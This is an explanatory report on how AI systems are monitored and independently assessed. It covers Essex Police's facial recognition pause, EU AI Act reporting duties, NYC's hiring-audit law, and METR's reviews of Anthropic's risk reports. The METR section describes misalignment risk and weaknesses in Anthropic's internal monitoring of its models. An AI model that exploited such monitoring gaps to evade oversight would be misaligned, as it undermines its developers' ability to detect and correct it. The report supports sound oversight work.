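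For these reasons, the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of errors. If staff report one harmful letter in ten, and a training day raises that to two in ten, reports will double although the letters are no worse. Reports are better for discovering kinds of failure nobody thought to look for, and the random sample can then show how common those failures are.

Another problem with public incident databases is that they depend heavily on the news. Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition in August 2025, but the entry in the OECD's international monitor, *Essex Police Suspends Live Facial Recognition Over Racial Bias* (2026), dates from March 2026, when the press reported the suspension. Rao and colleagues also note that each database has its own inclusion criteria, so totals from different databases are not comparable.

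### What the EU AI Act will require

Three articles of the EU's AI Act make monitoring and reporting legal duties for high-risk systems. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the regulator without undue delay. They must also report any serious incident immediately, to the supplier first.

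Article 72 applies to suppliers, which the Act calls providers. They must have a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to report serious incidents to the regulator in the country where they happened. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The supplier must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure.

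These duties will start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices. Both dates are later than those the Act originally set.

The articles should help more with sudden, obvious failures than with slow ones. Six months of logs would not be enough for the hospital above, whose random sample takes three years to reveal a doubling. The 15 days start only when the supplier learns of the incident. Article 72 exempts the sensitive operational data of police forces, so a company that sells face-search software may hear of a wrongful arrest only if the police report it.

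### Agreeing in advance when to stop

Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a risky system but sets no numerical limit for the risk. A *stopping rule* sets a limit and specifies the measure, the period, the person who must act, what staff will do instead, and what has to happen before use resumes. For example, the hospital could return to the previous version of DischargeDraft, or to letters written by doctors, if the pharmacist found 13 seriously wrong drafts in 525 letters. It could stop on the same day if an error that a doctor had missed put a patient in intensive care.

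Choosing the measure afterwards can lead to a dispute that nobody can settle. Vadlamani and colleagues cite COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by a different measure, under which a given score meant the same risk for both groups. The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same data because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as unfair.

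A rule can also be too strict. Stopping a useful system means losing its benefits, and if false alarms keep stopping it, managers will start to ignore the rule. Smaller steps, such as excluding one group of patients while somebody investigates, can reduce that loss.

### How Essex Police stopped

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with an algorithm from the Israeli company Corsight and a threshold of 55. According to *Equality impact assessment* by Jennings (2026), the officer who authorises the deployments, the system had scanned 2,586,230 faces and produced 120 arrests and four false alerts by the time the force stopped using it.

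The first false alert, in October 2024, came from a thumbnail on the watchlist. Corsight changed the software to reject thumbnails, but on 18 August 2025 the software accepted one of only 1.9 kilobytes and flagged the wrong person. Two more false alerts followed on 23 and 26 August, and the force paused deployments on the 26th. If four false alerts fell at random over a year, three would come this close together less than 1% of the time. Deployments may have been more frequent in summer, which would make the cluster less surprising, but the force still had good reason to investigate.

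The published accounts give different reasons for the pause. Jennings links it to the false alerts, but also lists it among the responses to a University of Cambridge study of bias. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the study as the reason. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, based on a company announcement, attributes it to an ICO audit, but the ICO says the force had already paused by then. The force made the decision itself, and with a written stopping rule it could have pointed to the limit that the system had crossed.

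### What the two tests found

Essex Police had commissioned the Cambridge study and a second test by the National Physical Laboratory. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* and Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describe the Cambridge results. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports the laboratory's results.

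| | University of Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 188 actors walked past police cameras in Chelmsford | Software searched 2022 footage of 401 volunteers in London and Cardiff |
| People on the watchlist identified, at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89% |
| Correct identification by ethnic group | Black people identified significantly more often | Black men 94%, white men 86%; differences between groups not significant |
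| False alerts | Six people, four of them Black | Seven alerts, involving three people, at threshold 55 |

The gap between 51% and 89% matters as much as the finding on bias. Before the pause, the system raised 350 correct alerts. If it recognises 89% of the people it is looking for, it missed about 40 others who walked past; at 51%, it missed about 340. The laboratory's conditions were probably easier, because its volunteers had new photographs, walked past in bright weather and had been told not to look down at their phones.

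The force already had some evidence for the lower figure. After the false alert in October 2024, officers replayed that day's footage with the threshold at 40. The software flagged four people who appeared to be on the watchlist, in addition to the four it had correctly flagged on the day. That suggests it had missed about half, although the officers could not confirm the extra matches. Replaying footage is an easy check that other forces could use.

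Essex Police's conclusion that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification is too reassuring. Wilding and Booth report that Black people made up a quarter of the Cambridge sample but four of the six people misidentified, which the study called unlikely to be due to chance alone. Chance would produce four or more out of six about 4% of the time. In the laboratory's test, the published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of the seven false alerts. That is too few people to establish or rule out a bias at a threshold of 55. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory found significant differences in false alerts between groups, with the highest rate among Black women.

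### How Essex Police restarted

During the pause, Corsight altered the algorithm and told the force that it had reduced the disparity. The force raised the minimum face size that the system would compare. Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent advisory body, told the force to take both studies seriously, ask the two teams together why their results differed, and plan regular tests. The Cambridge team had suggested a lower threshold, but Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, told the force that lowering it to 51 would raise the identification rate by 1.7 percentage points and might not be worth the extra false alarms. He also advised against raising it above 55, because the system would miss more offenders.

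In March 2026, an Essex Police spokesperson said the force was confident enough to resume live facial recognition (Computer Weekly, *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*). It resumed in April with the threshold still at 55. The force plans to review alerts and their outcomes by age, sex and ethnicity every quarter. Its current policy gives the commander of each deployment absolute discretion to suspend it (Essex Police, 2026).

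Biometric Update reports that the first 22 deployments after the restart scanned 353,000 faces and led to 57 arrests, with no false alerts. This is weak evidence of improvement, because at the rate before the pause, about one false alert per 647,000 faces, the force would have had a 58% chance of seeing none in 353,000.

Other figures deserve more attention. The system now raises an alert for about one face in 2,000, compared with one in 7,400 before the pause, although the watchlists are of similar size. The new algorithm may recognise more people, or the force may be choosing better locations, but somebody should explain drift this large. Essex Police also list one "incorrect intervention" at a deployment with no incorrect alerts, which could be a typing error or an officer stopping the wrong person. The same web page gives the number of faces scanned before the pause as "more than 108,000",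 but the figure in the equality assessment is about 24 times as large. Nobody can calculate a reliable error rate until the force resolves such discrepancies.

The restart also relied partly on the supplier's assurances. Essex Police give no results from an independent test of the altered algorithm, although the ICO wants all forces to test for bias routinely.

A written rule could have covered both decisions. For example, the force could agree to pause after three false alerts within 30 days. If false alerts averaged four a year, chance alone would trigger a pause in about 7% of years. The rule should also set a date for the retest, because the actual pause lasted about seven months, and the force would have made some 70 arrests in that time at the earlier rate. Before the cameras returned, an independent team would test the altered software on the force's own cameras, and someone other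 than the officer who authorises deployments would decide whether the results were good enough.

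## Choosing an independent assessor and judging the assessment

Two outside studies of Essex Police's old face-matching software gave different figures for how many wanted people the cameras recognised. When the force resumed using face matching, it had published no outside test of the altered version. Hiring an *independent assessor*, a body outside both supplier and deployer, is therefore not enough to show that a system is reliable. The value of the assessment also depends on who pays the assessor, what it may see, which standard it applies and what it may publish.

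### What each party can find

| Who checks | Well placed to find | Likely to miss | Reason to look away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Faults in training data; errors that appear after a software change | What staff do with the outputs | A bad result may cost sales |
| Deployer | Hurried reviews, wrongful arrests, use for a forbidden purpose | How the supplier trained the model; whether other deployers do better | A bad result embarrasses whoever chose the system |
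| Independent assessor | Assumptions that supplier and deployer share; differences between deployers | Anything nobody shows it; habits that staff drop during a visit | A bad result may cost it future work or access |

None of these checks can replace the others. The National Physical Laboratory could measure the Cognitec algorithm's bias from outside the police, but its test could not show what investigators believed about search results. That took an inspection by HMICFRS. A lawyer at a large car company told Kim and colleagues that they couldn't "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. That knowledge is a real advantage and a good reason for an assessor to interview insiders, but it does not justify letting them assess their own work.

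### Payment, access, standards and publication

An assessor that hopes for more work from the organisation it is judging has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. Suppose a firm charges £40,000 for a yearly assessment and expects nine more years of work. Failing the client could cost it £360,000. Payment in advance doesn't remove this incentive, because the money at risk is future income. An honest result is still possible despite the incentive, since Essex Police commissioned the Cambridge study that found a racial disparity in the force's cameras.

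AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out terms for assessors who work inside AI companies. The company should not own or govern the assessors, have other significant business with them or tie any reward to their findings. The assessors should keep full editorial control. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the Forum's separate independence standard still has large gaps. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and an assessor's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

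Bak-Coleman also points out that an assessor who takes no money may still want access again next year. Disclosure rules could close the other gaps, but this one remains as long as the company decides who gets access.

An assessor's access limits what it can conclude. From public documents, it can check only whether the supplier's claims are consistent. If it can run the product, it can measure errors on its own cases, and internal records may reveal unpublished failures. But access is not evidence (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026), because an assessor could spend months in a supplier's offices without testing the claim that matters to the buyer.

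A useful standard specifies what would count as failing and covers what the buyer needs assessed. A supplier can hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, even if nobody has measured whether its face search identifies the right person. Buyers also can't yet rely on assessors' qualifications. In 2025 the UK government found that no certificate of competence in AI assurance came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

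Publication matters because most people who depend on an assessment did not commission it. At a minimum, they need to know which version of the system the assessor examined, what methods the assessor used, what the results were, what the assessor asked for but did not get, and who could change the text of the report.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. One danger they cover is *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out numbered claims about this danger and describes how the company monitors the use of its models internally. Anthropic described specific weaknesses of that monitoring only in a private version of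 the report.

METR's reviewers read the private version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than good safeguards or alignment training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

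Someone who read only the public version could therefore have reached the right conclusion partly for the wrong reason. This will matter when models become more capable, because the safety argument will then have to rely more on the monitoring.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own document, so they did not test the monitoring it described. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, though METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented.

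Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced wider access, similar to an employee's, for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can still require redactions. Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

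In its next assessment, in November, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

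Anthropic removed nothing when it held a veto, but it removed most of the best evidence when it could only redact, so readers need to know both what rights a company had over the text and how it used them.

The private documents again differed from the public ones. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording may have been accurate, but it sounds more reassuring than "about two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early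 warning threshold.

Critics doubt that METR can act as a check. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. SE Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But METR has published unwelcome findings more than once. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. Such findings make simple favouritism less likely, but nobody knows what an assessor without those ties would have found, and METR can't order Anthropic to change anything.

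### Scoring process and outcomes separately

Kim and colleagues' framework, presented at the FAccT conference in June 2026, is meant for ordinary deployed systems. The assessor identifies and interviews people in six roles, from leaders and developers to end-users and affected communities. The assessor also collects the system's data, code, models and documents, then scores each stage of its life, from the decision to use AI to monitoring.

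Each topic gets one score for the process people followed and another for the outcome, since a single score could hide a poor outcome behind a good process. Both scores use four levels: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. One topic is whether the system fits existing work. A police force could earn a high process score by studying how detectives already identify suspects and winning their agreement to a new method. It would still get the lowest outcome score if the old method worked better in every relevant way.

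The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The lowest grade is a good idea, because an assessor who was refused the data can't simply average the scores that remain.

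Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems and interviewed six experts. At a large private firm, they spoke to four people who had worked on a tool for tagging business documents. Managers had pushed for the tool because they wanted to show that the firm was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it was feasible. The developers had not properly consulted the intended users, and the firm never deployed it. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool that was still being tested for allocating housing assistance. One end-user wanted to know how the model affected people who needed housing, but had no way to find out.

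The pilots suggest that the interviews can uncover serious problems, including some that an accuracy test would miss. They provide almost no evidence about the outcome scores, because the researchers did not collect data, performance results or documentation for either system. Both pilots seem to deserve the lowest grade on the framework's own scale. The researchers also used the first pilot to design the scoring scheme, so that pilot was not an independent test of it. They interviewed nobody from an affected community.

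The experts were mostly positive, but they had seen only a ten-minute presentation. Three expected that differences in assessors' skills or judgement, among other things, could cause errors. A buyer could check for this by having two assessors grade the same system separately. Part of the study's funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance. That doesn't invalidate the findings, but any assessment should disclose such a link, as Kim and colleagues do. Nobody has yet shown that systems improve after an assessment of this kind.

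### New York City's hiring-tool law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of some automated hiring tools. An employer that screens candidates with such a tool must have had it audited within the past year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The audit mainly consists of *impact ratios*. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by ethnic group and for combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who are good at the job, or whether recruiters look at anything besides its ranking.

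The duty is also easy to avoid. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion, or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters have enough discretion to put the tool outside the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The study couldn't establish how many of the others were breaking the law, because outsiders can't see which employers use a tool the law covers.

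The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department relied on complaints and had received only two. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's helpline did not reach the right place.

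It is unsurprising that there are few complaints, because a candidate whose employer never sends the notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected the application. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An enforcement body with the power to ask every large employer which tools it uses would have found out far more than one that waited for complaints.

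### The remedies on offer

| Remedy | What it could improve | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A profession of assessors (UK roadmap) | Skills and ethics | Suppliers can still withhold information |
| Certification of outcomes | Buyers can compare products | Whether results carry over to another site |
| A US clearinghouse | Companies can't pick a lenient assessor | What happens to companies that stay out |
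| Assessors inside the company | Access to internal evidence | The company can redact findings or end the arrangement |

The UK roadmap deals first with individual assessors. The government planned to convene a group to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for them, and to work out what information they need. Registration or certification could follow, perhaps beginning with auditors. The government thought it was too early to accredit whole firms. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance techniques, with a first round due in spring 2026. That government ended in 2026, so anyone relying on these plans will need to check which ones its successor has kept.

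Papakonstantinou and colleagues want a certificate that combines a minimum standard of governance with independently verified evidence that a system does some good. They point out that voluntary openness can penalise honest companies, because a company that documents its weaknesses helps competitors and people who want to sue it, while a rival that discloses nothing avoids this. A certificate could let a company prove its quality to an assessor in confidence instead. However, a system's benefits depend on where it is used. Live facial recognition led to many arrests in Croydon but none in the railway trial, so a certificate based on Croydon would have misled the railway police.

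The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign one to each job and finance the system through opt-in industry fees. An auditor that the company could not choose, either directly or through its funding, would have less reason to please it. The proposal would also partly answer a question that *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) raises about the White House's AI accord: who audits the AI auditors? Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so her firm could gain from stricter rules about who qualifies.

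Good evidence from pollution control supports the clearinghouse's central idea. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions.

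The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether assignment alone would have worked. Pollution also has an agreed unit and a legal limit, which most AI systems lack. Companies with the most to hide may be the least likely to opt in. But a police force or hospital group could copy the idea without waiting for Congress, by letting an outside body choose the assessor and repeating a sample of the tests.

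CDT's warnings apply to all four remedies. A badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The last could happen, for instance, if a law let companies choose their own certifiers and gave them immunity from lawsuits once certified.

### The case against compulsory checks

Outside checks are slow and expensive, and small suppliers are least able to pay for them. The UK roadmap cites a survey in which certification of security products under an established scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the price. An AI supplier could replace its model before the certificate arrived. To reduce the burden, lawmakers can reserve compulsory checks for uses in which people could lose their liberty, health or livelihood, and deployers can share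 the expense. Twenty hospitals that split the £100,000 cost of assessing one product would pay £5,000 each, though each would still have to test its own use of the product.

Standards are a harder problem. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously difficult to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. A law that requires today's tests could keep bad ones in use for years. This is a bigger concern for general-purpose assistants than for face searches, where testers know what a false match is and how to count it. Even for assistants, a law could require assessors to publish their methods, the version tested and the results without prescribing the test.

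The most serious objection may be that a worthless certificate can be worse than none, because an officer who has heard that a system is certified may check its matches less carefully. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations will undergo assurance for show. New York's experience partly supports the objection, since an audit there can comply with the law without examining a hiring tool's real effects. But without outside checks, buyers have only the supplier's own claims, which are no more reliable. The better response is to require assessors to state what they did not examine, and to give some public body the power to inspect a sample of assessments.

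The case for a compulsory check is strong when a face search can lead to an arrest, provided the law also gives the assessor a right to the evidence and somebody enforces it.

### Reading an assessment

Anyone handed an assessment can ask seven questions:

1. Who chose and paid the assessor, and what could it lose by giving a bad verdict?
2. Which version, settings and place of use did it examine?
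3. What did it see, and what did anyone refuse to show it?
4. Which standard did it apply, and what result would have been a failure?
5. Did it measure outcomes, or only read and hear about the process?
6. Who could change or block the report, and did they?
7. Which changes, or what date, would make the findings out of date?

Suppose a police force receives this summary of an invented product from an invented firm:

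> Larkfield Assurance has independently certified FaceFinder as trustworthy. Our experts reviewed the supplier's policies, interviewed six of its engineers and confirmed 99.4% accuracy on images the supplier provided. Trained officers check every match. We found strong alignment with international best practice and no significant concerns. The supplier approved this summary. The full report is confidential.

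Larkfield doesn't name its client, but the supplier approved the text, which suggests that the supplier was the client. Larkfield also doesn't give the software version or threshold, so the 99.4% means little. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the Cognitec algorithm had a similar hit rate at a threshold that also returned many wrong candidates. If Larkfield's figure is a hit rate, FaceFinder could also have returned many wrong candidates.

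The assessors interviewed engineers but apparently no officers, so they give no basis for saying that officers check every match. They don't name the best practice or describe what would have failed the assessment. They don't report on arrests, missed offenders or complaints, or give a date for a new assessment. The assessors disclose that the supplier provided the test images and approved the summary's wording, which are both reasons to trust the summary less.

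The force should ask Larkfield for the version, the threshold and the false positive rate for each ethnic group, and offer to sign a confidentiality agreement so that it can read the full report. If Larkfield or the supplier refuses, the certificate is evidence only that the supplier has written policies, and the force would still have to test FaceFinder on its own pictures.
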